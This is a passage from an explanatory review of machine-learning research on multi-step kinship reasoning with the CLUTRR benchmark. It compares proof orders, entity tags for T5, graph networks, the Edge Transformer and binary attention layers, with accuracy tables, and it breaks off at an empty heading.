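Angelard-Gontier's later thesis compares these results with methods for much larger models. Models with hundreds of billions of weights solve more problems with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains examples worked out step by step, than when they answer directly. On CLUTRR, the direct model did better. Angelard-Gontier also describes LAMBADA, a system that works backwards from the goal using prompts to Google's PaLM model. It beat earlier methods on another logic benchmark, ProofWriter. LAMBADA works backwards to avoid a forward search that grows too large, so its success does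 not confirm that putting the answer first helps a small transformer copy it.

### Where the answer stands in the text

Gontier and colleagues favour the explanation that order has an effect because the models look for the answer at the positions where it appeared in training. This is the explanation that fits the copying errors on the named puzzles.

The printed Betty puzzle gives an estimate of how far the answer moves with each added level. With a vocabulary of only 90 tokens, each word is a token. A story sentence such as "Gregorio is a brother of Natasha." takes about seven tokens including the full stop, and a proof step takes about 24. Going up one level adds one sentence to the story and one step to the proof. In a forward short proof, the answer comes after both additions, so it moves about 31 tokens. In a backward proof, the answer comes in the first step, after the story and the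 question, so it moves only about seven.

At level 3, the answer in a forward short proof is about 31 tokens from the nearest position where the model found it in training. In a backward proof the distance is about seven. Each fact has five possible wordings, so the length of a story varies a little within a level. This variation may be enough to cover seven tokens, but a few slightly longer sentences can't make up 31. Long proofs vary more in length, which may explain why the forward long model succeeded at level 3 and the forward short model failed.

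Gontier and colleagues tested this, as on the named puzzles, by supplying the correct proof in the prompt. All the proof-trained models then beat the direct model up to level 6, but their accuracy still fell with length beyond that. The forward short model got only about 7% right at level 7 and nothing at levels 8 to 10. When it had to write its own proof, it got 39% right at level 7, although 92% of those proofs were invalid. Gontier and colleagues report that a correct proof helps models on longer chains, but it hurt this one. This may be because the model ended its own proofs at a familiar length, so it guessed the answer at a familiar position.

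Copying cannot explain the whole decline, because the direct model has no proof to copy from and still fell from 75% at level 8 to 20% at level 10. Position could still affect the direct model, since the question comes later when the story is longer. The 2019 experiments by Sinha and colleagues suggest a further cause. They trained models on short chains and tested them on chains of up to ten facts. Every model got worse as the chains grew, including the graph network, which has no tokens or positions, so part of the difficulty of long chains on CLUTRR remains even without text. The graph network also improved more than any other model when level-4 chains were added to the training data.

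### Larger, pretrained and two-part networks

A third reviewer of Gontier and colleagues' paper called the dataset "somewhat toy", with its 90 tokens and few relations, and noted that ordinary language models have 100 million weights or more. The researchers agreed that CLUTRR is a toy dataset, but argued that this lets them control the difficulty and that failures on a task with only 8,000 facts deserve a closer look. The reviewer raised the score from 4 to 5 but still doubted that the results would carry over to other reasoning tasks.

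To test whether size mattered, Gontier and colleagues trained a network with about 145 million weights and 20 blocks, four times as many blocks as the small network, on backward short proofs. In their reply to the reviewers, they put its generalisation at 43%, against 46% for the small network trained on the same data. It also did no better than the small direct model. The number of blocks therefore probably doesn't limit the length of chain that the small network can handle. However, they tested only one order of proof, and the large network started from random weights, so it had none of the knowledge that ordinary large models acquire from web text.

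To test the effect of pretraining, Gontier and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-2 with about 125 million weights. One started from OpenAI's training on a large collection of web pages and the other from random weights. Both then trained on the puzzles. The pretrained version generally did better, with clear gains for backward short proofs and direct answers but hardly any for forward short proofs. Pretraining did not remove the difficulty with the order of the proof.

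This comparison used only crowd-written stories. The pretrained GPT-2 had been trained on far more varied English than the other network, so its advantage may have come from extracting the facts better, combining them better, or both. The same experiment on fixed sentences, where extraction is nearly trivial, would have distinguished these possibilities.

Gontier and colleagues also tried an encoder-decoder, a transformer in which one part reads the story and question and the other writes the proof and answer. It had five blocks in each part and 5.22 million weights, and it did poorly at levels 3 and 5 as well as beyond level 6. They suggest that this design is more sensitive to the length of the training texts. Like the forward short model, this network failed on intermediate lengths even though its training data included every fact in the test.

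### What changed along with the names

Replacing the 272 names with twenty labels raised accuracy from near chance to at least 85% up to level 6, as the conjecture about too many people predicts. However, this replacement changed several things at once.

| | Named puzzles | Labelled puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| People or labels | 272 | 20 |
| Possible facts | 1,479,680 | 8,000 |
| Test facts seen in training | 5.5% to 15.5% | 100% |
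| Test proof steps seen in training | 0% to 2.1% | 50.9% to 73.1% |
| Stories per person or label | about 5,500 | about 75,000 |

Any of these differences could explain the improvement. The conjecture is that the number of people matters because it affects how well the model represents each of them. But a model might represent named people well and still fail because it cannot handle new facts or new proof steps. The table also leaves out a shortcut that probably works on the named puzzles, which is to memorize how two people are related. Random labels prevent this, so the model has to learn the real task. Finally, labels have no gender, so the labelled model must infer the gender of the answer from the relation words in the story, whereas a model with names can partly guess it.

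The labelled test shows that the model can handle new proof steps when it has already seen the facts. The test contains no new facts, so it doesn't show whether the same model could handle a few of them.

### Placeholders with fixed and learned vectors

The original benchmark's experiments used a small pool of placeholder tokens instead of names. Sinha and colleagues drew the placeholders at random for each story to avoid two problems. If everyone shared a single "unknown" token, the model couldn't tell apart the two people in the question. If they had handed out the placeholders in the same order in every story, a token such as "@entity-1" would indicate where a person appears, and a model could fit the training data by relying on those positions.

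They then compared three ways of choosing the placeholders' embeddings:

- each placeholder gets a random vector that stays fixed throughout training;
- each placeholder gets a new random vector in every epoch (one pass through the training data);
- the vectors start out random and training adjusts them, as it does for ordinary words.

The comparison used the graph network and a bidirectional LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the text word by word in both directions. With the LSTM, fixed vectors gave the best accuracy on longer chains, though Sinha and colleagues call the advantage minor. The choice made practically no difference with the graph network.

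This result is more direct evidence about the conjecture than anything in the labelled experiment. If a network needed to learn a good embedding for each person, trainable vectors should have done better than fixed random ones, but they did slightly worse. A random vector only distinguishes a person from the others, and in these stories that was enough. However, the network was an LSTM, not a transformer, and every placeholder in a small pool occurs very often. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether training spoils the vectors of 272 names that each appear with only some of the possible relatives. Researchers have since tried frozen vectors in transformers, for symbols absent from the training data.

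### Separating the causes

The two experiments of Gontier and colleagues differ in both the number of people and the share of facts seen in training. One has many people and few facts seen, and the other has few people and all facts seen. Testing many people with all facts seen, and few people with few facts seen, would show which change mattered.

To test the case with many people and all facts, an experimenter would keep the 272 names and generate a new family, with newly drawn names, for every story. If the stories drew evenly on the roughly 740,000 facts that fit the names' genders, about 850,000 stories would include 99% of them. That is less than three times the 300,000 stories the researchers used. Fewer than 1% of the possible proof steps with 272 people would occur in this training set, so nearly every step in the test would be new, although nearly every fact would have appeared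 in training. If the model succeeded, it would mean that 272 people are not too many to represent, and that the model failed the named test because its training stories contained limited facts. If it failed, that would be evidence for the conjecture or for trouble with new steps.

For the opposite case, the experimenter would keep the twenty labels and leave some facts out of training, starting with 10% and then trying 50% and 90%. At 10%, each pair of labels would still occur with about eighteen of the twenty relations, so remembering pairs would remain useless, and the test could use only the missing facts. If the number of people is the problem, a model with twenty labels should stay accurate in all three cases. If the shortcut is the problem, accuracy should hold up at first and collapse as each pair is left with only one or two relations to remember.

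New proof steps need a separate check. Twenty labels form 1,140 trios. The experimenter could reserve 5% of these trios for the test and exclude any training story that contains all three labels of a reserved trio. Level-2 puzzles about the reserved trios would then consist entirely of old facts and new steps. Gontier and colleagues could also run a version of this check without new training by splitting their existing level-2 test into the 73% of puzzles with an old step and the 27% with a new one, and comparing the model's accuracy on the two groups.

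## Adding entity types to a pretrained model

In 2020, Gontier and colleagues got their models to work by removing the names from the puzzles. In 2022, they kept every name, added a general label beside it, and used a model pretrained on ordinary text. This study is the closest thing so far to a direct test of their conjecture about the number of people.

Gontier and colleagues used T5-small, an encoder-decoder with six blocks in each half and about 60 million weights. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 300,000 puzzles at the usual three levels, written in fixed sentences, and tested it on 10,000 puzzles at each level from 2 to 10. As in the 2020 test on named people, the names and relations were familiar, but only 9.58% of the facts were. The model answered directly, without a proof.

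The names do not seem to come evenly from the whole list. The five level-3 test puzzles that the researchers print have twenty places for names in total, but only ten different people fill them, and Stephanie is in four of the five puzzles. Random draws from 272 names would have produced about nineteen different people, so these puzzles probably come in batches from a few families, as the 2020 ones seem to have done. However, Bryant is Stephanie's father in one puzzle and her brother in another, so a pair of names does not always determine the relation.

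### Tagging the names

The labels come from spaCy, a program that finds names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, organisation or country. For each type, the researchers added numbered tags to T5's vocabulary, each with a random embedding. The kinship puzzles use PERSON_1 to PERSON_20. The researchers then made a second version of every story, with a tag in place of each name. "Florence is Gregorio's sister" might become "PERSON_3 is PERSON_11's sister", and Gregorio stays PERSON_11 throughout that story. The numbers change at random between stories, and each time a story is repeated in training.

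When T5 splits a name into several tokens, the tagged version repeats the tag once per token, so the two versions have the same length and their positions line up.

Every entity in a CLUTRR story is a person, so entity types don't distinguish one from another. The tagged version does, however, mark certain tokens as names and give each person a random number that stays the same at every mention. This number serves the same purpose as the twenty labels from 2020.

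### Five ways to use the tags

Below, X stands for the original text, X_s for the tagged version, and emb for looking up the embedding of each token.

**Summed embeddings.** The tag's embedding is added to the name's before the encoder starts:

input = emb(X) + mask × emb(X_s) + positional

The mask is 1 where the two versions differ and 0 elsewhere, so only the names change. The last term gives each token's position. Florence enters the network as the sum of the vectors for "Florence" and PERSON_3.

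**Joined embeddings.** Here the two vectors stand end to end, which gives 1,024 numbers, and a matrix W₁ that the model learns shrinks them back to 512:

input = [emb(X); emb(X_s)] · W₁ + positional

Words that are not names have no tag, so they share one extra embedding. This changes the pretrained embedding of every word in the story and adds about 525,000 weights.

**Summed encodings.** The encoder runs twice with the same weights, once on each version, and outputs H and H_s. The decoder receives H + H_s. Only the tags' embeddings are new.

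**Joined encodings.** The encoder again runs twice, but the decoder receives [H; H_s] · W₂, where W₂ is another matrix that reduces the dimension of the joined vectors.

**Extra loss.** The tags are not an input at all. During training the model has to produce both the answer Y and the tagged story, and the loss is the average of the two errors:

loss = ½ CE(X_s, softmax(H_dec · W_abs)) + ½ CE(Y, softmax(H_dec · W_lm))

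CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct tokens a low probability. H_dec is the decoder's output, W_lm holds the ordinary unembedding vectors, and W_abs holds a second set that starts as a copy of them. Training this way took about twice as long, but the model can answer a new puzzle without a tagger.

### Accuracy by level

| Level | No tags | Summed embeddings | Joined embeddings | Summed encodings | Joined encodings | Extra loss |
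|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 85.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 86.1% | 74.7% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 74.6% | 35.6% | 86.9% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
| 5 | 61.5% | 59.3% | 42.0% | 89.9% | 70.2% | 59.3% |
| 6 | 54.2% | 64.3% | 40.2% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| 7 | 56.6% | 67.7% | 74.3% | 87.2% | 69.1% | 61.3% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 65.1% | 78.2% | 85.1% | 63.8% | 52.8% |
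| 9 | 42.6% | 58.9% | 77.9% | 84.3% | 61.9% | 47.8% |
| 10 | 56.8% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 85.5% | 74.0% | 61.3% |
| Average | 62.9% | 71.5% | 64.8% | 88.8% | 73.8% | 64.2% |

Level 2 matters most for the conjecture. The untagged model's perfect score there means it can read an unseen fact and apply a composition rule to it. It starts making errors when it has to chain several steps, scoring 65% at level 4 and 54% at level 6, both lengths it was trained on.

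Summed encodings raised those two scores to 87% and 86%, and accuracy stayed between 84% and 87% through level 10. The small direct model of 2020, which saw labels instead of names, had fallen to 20% by then. Gontier and colleagues attribute the advantage over summed embeddings to the depth of processing, since the tagged story passes through all the encoder's blocks. Another likely factor is that the second pass contains no names, so its output cannot depend on who the people are.

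The model with joined embeddings scored 36% and 40% at levels 4 and 6, which it had trained on, but 74% to 81% at levels 7 to 10, which it had not. The researchers do not explain this unexpected pattern. The untagged model also did better at level 10 than at level 9. The test sets may therefore differ in difficulty for reasons other than length, so comparing models at the same level is safer than comparing one model's scores across levels.

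The paper gives a margin for each average, such as ±0.18 for the untagged model. These margins match the spread of the nine scores in each column, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Gontier and colleagues report repeated runs for the question-answering datasets but not for CLUTRR. Chance could easily explain the 1.3-point lead of the extra loss, but the 26-point lead of summed encodings is too large and too consistent across levels for that.

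### Twenty tags or one

Gontier and colleagues trained all five versions both with twenty tags and with a single tag. With twenty, every person in a story has a different tag. With a single tag, every name becomes PERSON_1, so the tagged Betty puzzle has sentences like "PERSON_1 is PERSON_1's sister", and only the names show who is who.

| Method | Twenty tags | One tag |
|---|---|---|
| Summed embeddings | 71.5% | 75.0% |
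| Joined embeddings | 64.8% | 30.4% |
| Summed encodings | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| Joined encodings | 73.8% | 36.1% |
| Extra loss | 64.2% | 75.7% |

Using twenty tags improves the best method by 3.5 points and the two methods that join vectors by far more. According to the researchers, joining and then shrinking the vectors loses information about which name is which. Separate tags make up for some of that loss because the number still identifies the person. Addition avoids this problem because adding the same vector to "Florence" and "Gregorio" leaves the difference between them unchanged.

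The other two methods did better with one tag than with twenty. For the extra loss, this is probably because the model can't predict a random number. A model that has to write out the tagged story with twenty tags can only guess which one Florence received. After training, it always produced the right type on CLUTRR but almost never kept the numbers consistent within a story. Gontier and colleagues attribute this method's weak results to length, since a longer puzzle means a longer tagged story to write, but the method scored 11.5 points higher with one tag, when the tagged story was just as long.

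The paper calls the comparison inconclusive and continues with twenty tags. In the thesis version, Angelard-Gontier describes the one-tag models as weaker and more variable. This is true on average across the five methods, but not for every method.

These results count against part of the conjecture. With a single shared tag, three of the five methods scored between 12 and 22 points higher than the untagged model, even though the tag leaves 272 people to tell apart and makes no unseen fact familiar. The gains therefore cannot come from having fewer possible facts to learn. The shared tag marks "Florence" and "Gregorio" as the same kind of thing, and T5 may have had more trouble treating people alike than telling them apart.

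Nobody tested the tagged story without the names. If a model did as well on that as on the summed encodings, the names would contribute only a way to write the answer.

### Wrong tags

spaCy tagged the names in CLUTRR perfectly in the sample that the researchers checked by hand. To imitate a worse tagger, they spoiled 25%, 50% or 75% of the tags, either by switching the type or by deleting the tag, and measured accuracy at levels 7 to 10. Every method lost accuracy as the errors increased. From 50% upward, only the two methods that encode the stories separately still beat the untagged model, which averages 50% on those levels. This makes sense, because their encoder still reads an undamaged copy of the original story.

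### Longer chains of rules

Gontier and colleagues also tested the five methods on ProofWriter, the logic benchmark on which LAMBADA did well. Each problem lists facts such as "Charlie is furry" and rules such as "All furry people are nice", and the model has to decide whether another statement is true, false or unknown. A problem's depth is the number of rule applications needed to answer it. They trained T5-small on depths 0 to 2 and tested it on depths 0 to 5. spaCy does not recognise this dataset's categories, so they took the tags (person, animal, attribute and relation) from the grammar that generated the problems.

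| Depth | No tags | Summed embeddings | Summed encodings | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 95.6% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 87.9% | 81.0% | 75.3% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 83.7% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 77.3% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 85.3% | 84.0% | 80.6% |
| Overall | 89.8% | 90.9% | 88.4% | 91.8% |

Overall, the best method gains only two points, because most of the test consists of shallow problems that the untagged model already solves. At depth 5, the extra loss gains almost 11 points and summed embeddings gain 15. But all the tagged models score lower than the untagged model at depths 1 and 2, some slightly and others by a lot.

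The ranking also changed. Summed encodings, by far the best method on CLUTRR, came last on ProofWriter and did worse than the untagged model even at depth 3, which neither had trained on. The extra loss moved from near the bottom to the top. The researchers point out that ProofWriter problems are about equally long at every depth, so the model trained with the extra loss never has to write a tagged text of unfamiliar length. The one-tag result on CLUTRR suggests that this does not fully explain the improvement. The results do not establish one best way to add tags.

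ProofWriter is also weaker evidence about unseen facts, because the split holds out reasoning depths rather than facts, and the paper doesn't report how many facts the training and test sets share. The gains show that tags help with longer reasoning in a formal setting.

### Questions about ordinary text

On ordinary text, the gains nearly disappeared. HotpotQA's questions require combining information from two Wikipedia paragraphs, and Gontier and colleagues gave the model only those two. CoQA contains conversations about a passage, in which later questions depend on earlier ones. The researchers scored both by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the answer key.

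| Dataset | No tags | Extra loss | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.9 | 69.8 | 66.5 to 68.5 |
| CoQA | 74.4 | 74.9 | 72.3 to 74.2 |

Only the extra loss helped, by 0.9 points on HotpotQA and 0.5 on CoQA. The other four methods did slightly worse than no tags. Each figure is an average over three training runs. If the paper states the margin in the same units as elsewhere, the HotpotQA runs differed by about a point, so the gain is no larger than the variation between runs.

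Gontier and colleagues give three reasons why entity tags help less on ordinary text than on synthetic puzzles. The tagger makes more mistakes on ordinary text, with an F1 of about 88 compared with 100 on the puzzles. The questions about ordinary text need little reasoning, and the test questions need no more than the training questions. Ordinary language also has less of the formal structure that tags bring out.

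The tagger's mistakes are probably the least important of these reasons. On the synthetic puzzles, the researchers report that the tags stopped helping when around 50% of them were wrong, a far higher error rate than spaCy's on Wikipedia. The second reason is stronger. Neither dataset holds out combinations of familiar people and relations, so the tags had little to fix. Many HotpotQA questions can be answered from one paragraph. For example, one question asks which Mafia family William Cammisano belonged to, and the first paragraph names it.

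A smaller experiment in the appendix does test new combinations in natural questions. It uses GeoQuery, a set of geography questions that a model must turn into database queries. On a split by query length, the model with summed embeddings scored 27.1%, compared with 24.2% for the model without tags. On a split that held out combinations of query parts, the untagged model scored highest of the six, at 36.1%. But about 99% of the questions mention no more than one entity, so the model rarely has two entities to confuse.

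### Why T5 did so much better than the 2020 models

Even the untagged T5 did far better than the 2020 models on equally sparse facts, so transformers do not inherently fail on unseen facts about familiar people. Something about the 2020 models or their training made them fail, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell what.

The scoring was more lenient in 2022. The program also accepted the reversed fact, such as "Florence is Betty's granddaughter" for "Betty is Florence's grandmother", even if the reversed relation had the wrong gender. A reversed guess is right about as often as one in the expected order, so the leniency hardly matters and cannot raise a guesser's score to 63%.

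The encoder-decoder design is not enough by itself either, since the encoder-decoder model that Gontier and colleagues trained from scratch did poorly even on labelled puzzles. Size is harder to rule out as an explanation, because T5-small has more than twenty times as many weights as the small model that failed on the named puzzles.

That leaves pretraining as the most likely cause. T5 had presumably learned from web text that most of what one can say about Florence one can also say about Natasha. A network that starts from random weights has to learn this from the puzzles. Training T5-small from random weights on the same 300,000 puzzles would separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of size and design. The study does not include this experiment, though it would need little compute, since the CLUTRR models took only a few hours to train.

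Later research on larger models suggests that pretraining can supply something like the tags. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues found attention heads in early layers that turn input tokens into abstract variables, which is roughly what spaCy did for T5 as an external tool. *AbstRaL* describes a way to train models to construct such abstractions themselves, instead of showing them more instances of the same problem. The ability may be narrow, though. In *What is an “Abstract Reasoner”?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025) took language models that did poorly on abstract reasoning tasks and got near-perfect scores by adjusting only a small set of weights that encode the input, but the improvement did not necessarily carry over to other datasets.

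## Models that work on pairs of people instead of words

T5 and the 2020 transformers had to find the facts in a text before they could combine them. An experimenter can instead give a network the family graph directly. If a network fails on unseen facts because it represents people badly, a different representation should help, and the graph makes it easy to try one.

### Text against graphs

Sinha and colleagues made this comparison when they released CLUTRR in 2019. Their text models included bidirectional LSTMs and MAC, a network that reads the story several times, using the question to guide its attention. They also used BERT, a pretrained transformer, but froze its weights and trained a small network on its output. A second version had an LSTM on top of BERT.

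Their graph attention network keeps one vector per person and updates it in three rounds. In each round, a person's new vector is a weighted sum over that person's relatives, and each relative's contribution includes the label of the relation.

The models trained on 10,000 puzzles from levels 2 and 3, and the test used the same levels with new paraphrases. Some puzzles contained extra facts. Supporting facts add a second route between two people on the chain, irrelevant facts branch off the chain without rejoining it, and disconnected facts involve only people unconnected to the chain. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

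| Trained on | Tested on | LSTM with attention | MAC | BERT | BERT with LSTM | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 58% | 63% | 37% | 67% | 100% |
| Clean | Supporting | 76% | 71% | 28% | 66% | 24% |
| Clean | Irrelevant | 70% | 69% | 24% | 55% | 51% |
| Clean | Disconnected | 49% | 59% | 24% | 50% | 80% |
| Supporting | Supporting | 67% | 65% | 32% | 57% | 98% |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 51% | 56% | 25% | 53% | 93% |
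| Disconnected | Disconnected | 57% | 40% | 17% | 47% | 96% |

On clean puzzles the graph network made no errors. Its accuracy fell to 24% when the test added supporting facts, which close a loop in the graph, because its training graphs contained no loops. After training on graphs with loops, it scored 98%. So a network that receives every fact correctly can still learn to rely on the shape of its training graphs. The researchers write that disconnected facts did not hurt the graph network, but their table shows a drop of 20 points, though results varied widely between runs.

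Several text models did better when the test stories contained extra facts. Sinha and colleagues suspect that these facts contain hints, for instance about gender. This is plausible, because placeholders hide the gender that a first name would reveal.

The text models may have done worse than the graph network because they had trouble reading the sentences or because they had trouble reasoning about them. The researchers repeated the test on longer chains with a smaller set of paraphrases, and used the same paraphrases in training and testing. The text models then came close to the graph network, whether they had trained on levels 2 and 3 or on levels 2 to 4. The main difficulty was therefore unfamiliar wording. The smaller set also meant that each wording occurred more often in training, which could explain some of the improvement, but the results on fixed sentences support the same conclusion.

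The graph network also got worse as chains grew. One reason may be that after three rounds, a person's vector can contain information from at most three links away. In a level-10 puzzle, the two people in the question are ten links apart, so the middle of the chain can affect the answer only through a summary of the whole graph.

### One vector for each pair

Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau (2021), in *Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers*, attribute this failure to how transformers store relations. An ordinary transformer keeps one vector per word. To record that Gregorio is Natasha's brother, the vector for Gregorio has to hold both the relation and Natasha's identity. They suspect that mixing the two makes it hard to learn rules that apply to everyone.

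This idea is more specific than the conjecture of Gontier and colleagues. If it is right, having many people hurts performance because the vectors that identify them also store facts about them.

The Edge Transformer keeps a vector x_ij for every ordered pair of people i and j, including each person paired with themselves, so n people give n × n vectors. Each x_ij starts as the embedding of the relation given for i and j in the puzzle, or of a blank label if none is given. The network never receives the names, so "Florence is Gregorio's sister" and "Stephanie is Bryant's sister" start out as the same vector. It therefore has twenty kinds of fact to learn instead of 1.5 million.

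Each layer updates every pair by looking for a person who links its two members. For the pair (i, j) and a possible middle person l, it takes a query from the pair (i, l) and a key from the pair (l, j):

score(i, l, j) = (W_q x_il) · (W_k x_lj) / √d

Softmax turns these scores into weights α_ilj, one for each possible middle person. The value also depends on both pairs:

v_ilj = (V₁ x_il) ⊙ (V₂ x_lj)

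where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number. The update for the pair is the weighted sum of these values,

a_ij = W_o Σ_l α_ilj v_ilj

and a small feedforward network then processes each pair separately. The letters W and V stand for matrices that the network learns. Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau call this triangular attention because the pairs (i, l), (l, j) and (i, j) form a triangle.

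### A composition rule as a triangle

Three of the people in the Betty puzzle, Gregorio, Natasha and Betty, form nine ordered pairs. The pair (Gregorio, Natasha) starts as "brother", (Natasha, Betty) starts as "granddaughter", and the other seven start blank.

To update (Gregorio, Betty), the layer uses each of the three people in turn as the middle person. It combines "brother" with "granddaughter" through Natasha, two blanks through Gregorio, and two blanks through Betty. Suppose training has produced a score of 4 for the first combination and 0 for the other two. Natasha's weight is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2), or about 96%, so the update consists almost entirely of the product of "brother" and "granddaughter". The feedforward network only has to turn that product into "grandson".

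The rule that a granddaughter's brother is a grandson involves three people. If Howard, Kathleen and Wayne replace them, every number in the calculation stays the same, so a proof step about people who have never appeared together is no harder than one that appeared many times in training.

The full puzzle adds Florence and takes two layers. The first layer computes that Gregorio is Betty's grandson and that Florence is Natasha's sister. The second can reach the answer by combining "sister" and "grandson" through Gregorio, or "sister" and "granddaughter" through Natasha. In effect, the model works out the exhaustive long proof of Gontier and colleagues, doing many steps at once without writing them out.

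A layer can join two results from earlier layers, so the longest chain covered can double with each layer, from two facts to four, eight and then sixteen. If each layer added only one fact, eight layers would cover nine facts.

### Accuracy on longer chains

Bergen and colleagues tested an eight-layer network with 200 numbers per pair on CLUTRR graphs without extra facts. All eight layers share the same weights, so any rule the network learns is available at every step. They trained one version on 35,000 puzzles from levels 2 and 3, and another on the original 15,000 from levels 2 to 4. They also tried a simpler design in which the value depends only on x_il instead of on both pairs.

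| Trained on | Design | Level 6 | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 2 and 3 | Full | 82.0% | 74.3% | 66.9% | 61.8% | 58.1% |
| Levels 2 and 3 | One-pair value | 54.4% | 44.2% | 36.9% | 33.9% | 30.7% |
| Levels 2 to 4 | Full | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.3% | 92.3% | 92.1% |
| Levels 2 to 4 | One-pair value | 92.6% | 86.2% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 75.2% |

The reduced design scores 17 points lower at level 10 after training on levels 2 to 4, and 27 points lower after training on levels 2 and 3. Combining both facts in the value therefore contributes substantially to performance, as expected from the triangle example.

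The main competitor was a relation-aware transformer, which keeps one vector per person and feeds the relation labels into its attention. A second competitor also updated the relation vectors, but computed them from the vectors of the two people. The Edge Transformer beat both by wide margins in both training settings, though the paper shows their scores only as curves. The relation-aware transformer does not use names either, since its person vectors start as zeros, so removing the names is evidently not enough to make a transformer handle long chains.

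The paper's CLUTRR tests don't include an ordinary transformer. The paper compares one with the Edge Transformer on a grammar task, finding the links between the words of a question when the words are familiar but the phrases are new. On three test sets, the ordinary transformer got 75%, 59% and 48% of the sentences completely right, and the Edge Transformer got 97%, 90% and 89%. On translating questions into database queries, the Edge Transformer led by only about three points, with 25% against 21% for the closest comparable network. Its advantage is largest where the answer is itself a set of links between pairs.

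The 58% at level 10 also shows that the pair design does not guarantee correct rules. *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports 85% at that level for another graph network trained on the same levels 2 and 3, and 75% for a plain LSTM in the same comparison. An LSTM that receives a clean list of facts can keep a running result and update it with each new relation, which may be all that an unbranched chain needs. So vectors for pairs are not the only good way to combine clean facts.

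These tests cannot settle the conjecture about the number of people, because the Edge Transformer has no vectors for people that training could spoil, and without names no fact can count as unseen. However, its results make it unlikely that composition rules themselves are hard to learn.

### Learning rules as rules

Another approach is to train a system that proves its answers. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Minervini, Riedel and colleagues, 2020) describes a prover that works backwards from a goal, much as the CLUTRR generator does. Given the goal that Florence is Betty's granddaughter, it might look for a grandson of Betty whose sister is Florence.

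The prover represents relations as vectors, so two relations can match to a degree between 0 and 1, and a proof's score is that of its weakest match. The scores change smoothly with the vectors, so ordinary training can adjust the rules. A small network proposes a few rules for each goal, whereas earlier provers of this type tried every rule on every goal.

By finding the relation closest to each vector, Minervini and colleagues could read the prover's rules, such as "a child's child is a grandchild". The prover beat a range of graph and sequence networks on long chains. However, *R5* (2022), which presents a different rule learner, reports that the prover's accuracy still drops on longer stories. The prover also needs the family relations given as a graph, and its designers left free text as an open problem.

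### Yes-or-no attention

Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero*, the paper with the layer that learned the 62 rules, combines the triangle of the Edge Transformer with exact rules. It starts from a weakness of softmax, which is that many wrong candidates can together receive most of the weight even when each has a much lower score than the right one. In the example above, the right middle person had a score of 4 and the others 0, so the right one got 96% of the weight among three people. With the same scores, that weight falls to 85% among eleven people and to 5% among a thousand.

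Mohsenvand gives three reasons why attention fails as inputs grow. The first is this spreading of weight. Second, small errors in the learned scores, harmless among sixteen items, change the ranking among thousands. Third, a network that repeats the same layer passes slightly wrong numbers from one repetition to the next, and the errors build up.

The new layer avoids all three by replacing weights with yes-or-no decisions. For each ordered pair of people, it keeps one bit per relation, for example whether Gregorio is Betty's grandson. It switches a bit on if there is at least one middle person for whom both pairs, first to middle and middle to last, pass a learned test. The bit then stays on. Each repetition starts from the original input and the current bits, so no rounding errors carry over. During training, the layer computes its answer with the yes-or-no decisions but adjusts its parameters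 as if each decision were a smooth curve, because a sudden step has no slope to follow.

For CLUTRR, the layer learns a table that records which two relations produce which third. With twenty relations, the table has 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 entries. Training uses only the level-2 puzzles, with one repetition, and then freezes the table. Each of these puzzles needs a single rule, so its answer identifies the entry to switch on. Longer puzzles use the same table with more repetitions.

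### Results from the graphs

Given the graphs, the layer answered all 826 test puzzles from levels 5 to 10 correctly in each of six runs. The best system in the published comparison scores 98% at level 10. Across all levels, the version trained on levels 2 to 4 got 1,039 of 1,048 puzzles right. The nine it missed were short puzzles for which the benchmark's rules give two answers.

Mohsenvand scored four earlier versions on the same test puzzles before choosing the final one, so the perfect score partly comes from tuning to the test. The table of rules is stronger evidence because it matches the benchmark's 62 rules exactly, and correct rules work on puzzles of any length.

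The earlier builds show that short puzzles can be misleading. The first build switched on all 8,000 rules and got 6.7% right. The second found the 62 true rules along with 58 to 73 false ones. It still scored about 98% after training on levels 2 to 4, but about 80% after training on levels 2 and 3. The validation puzzles had the same levels as the training puzzles and did not reveal the false rules. A transformer that does well up to its longest training level may also have learned false rules, but it has no table of rules to inspect.

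### Results from simple sentences

Mohsenvand also attached a layer of this kind to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, which stayed frozen. The texts were lists of statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker", and each question asked whether one person is another's ancestor. After training on texts of at most 16 statements, the layer answered every test question correctly in texts of up to 1,000 statements, in all six runs. The language model alone got 44% of the yes-or-no questions right at 1,000 statements, no better than chance.

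The layer still has to identify when two statements mention the same person. It compares the language model's embeddings of the two names and treats the names as the same person if the embeddings are similar enough. This produced no wrong matches at any length, so the embeddings from ordinary pretraining were good enough to tell people apart.

The language model also read the sentences almost perfectly. It identified the parent in 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences, and a majority vote over sentences with the same wording corrected the other two. Mohsenvand then proved that each of the 23 layers that learned such tasks answers correctly at every length if the readings are correct and nobody is their own ancestor. The proof is possible because a layer that uses only bits is equivalent to a finite table. In a simpler test, a layer that passed on real numbers instead of bits fell to 71% accuracy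 with 256 facts.

### Results from crowd-written stories

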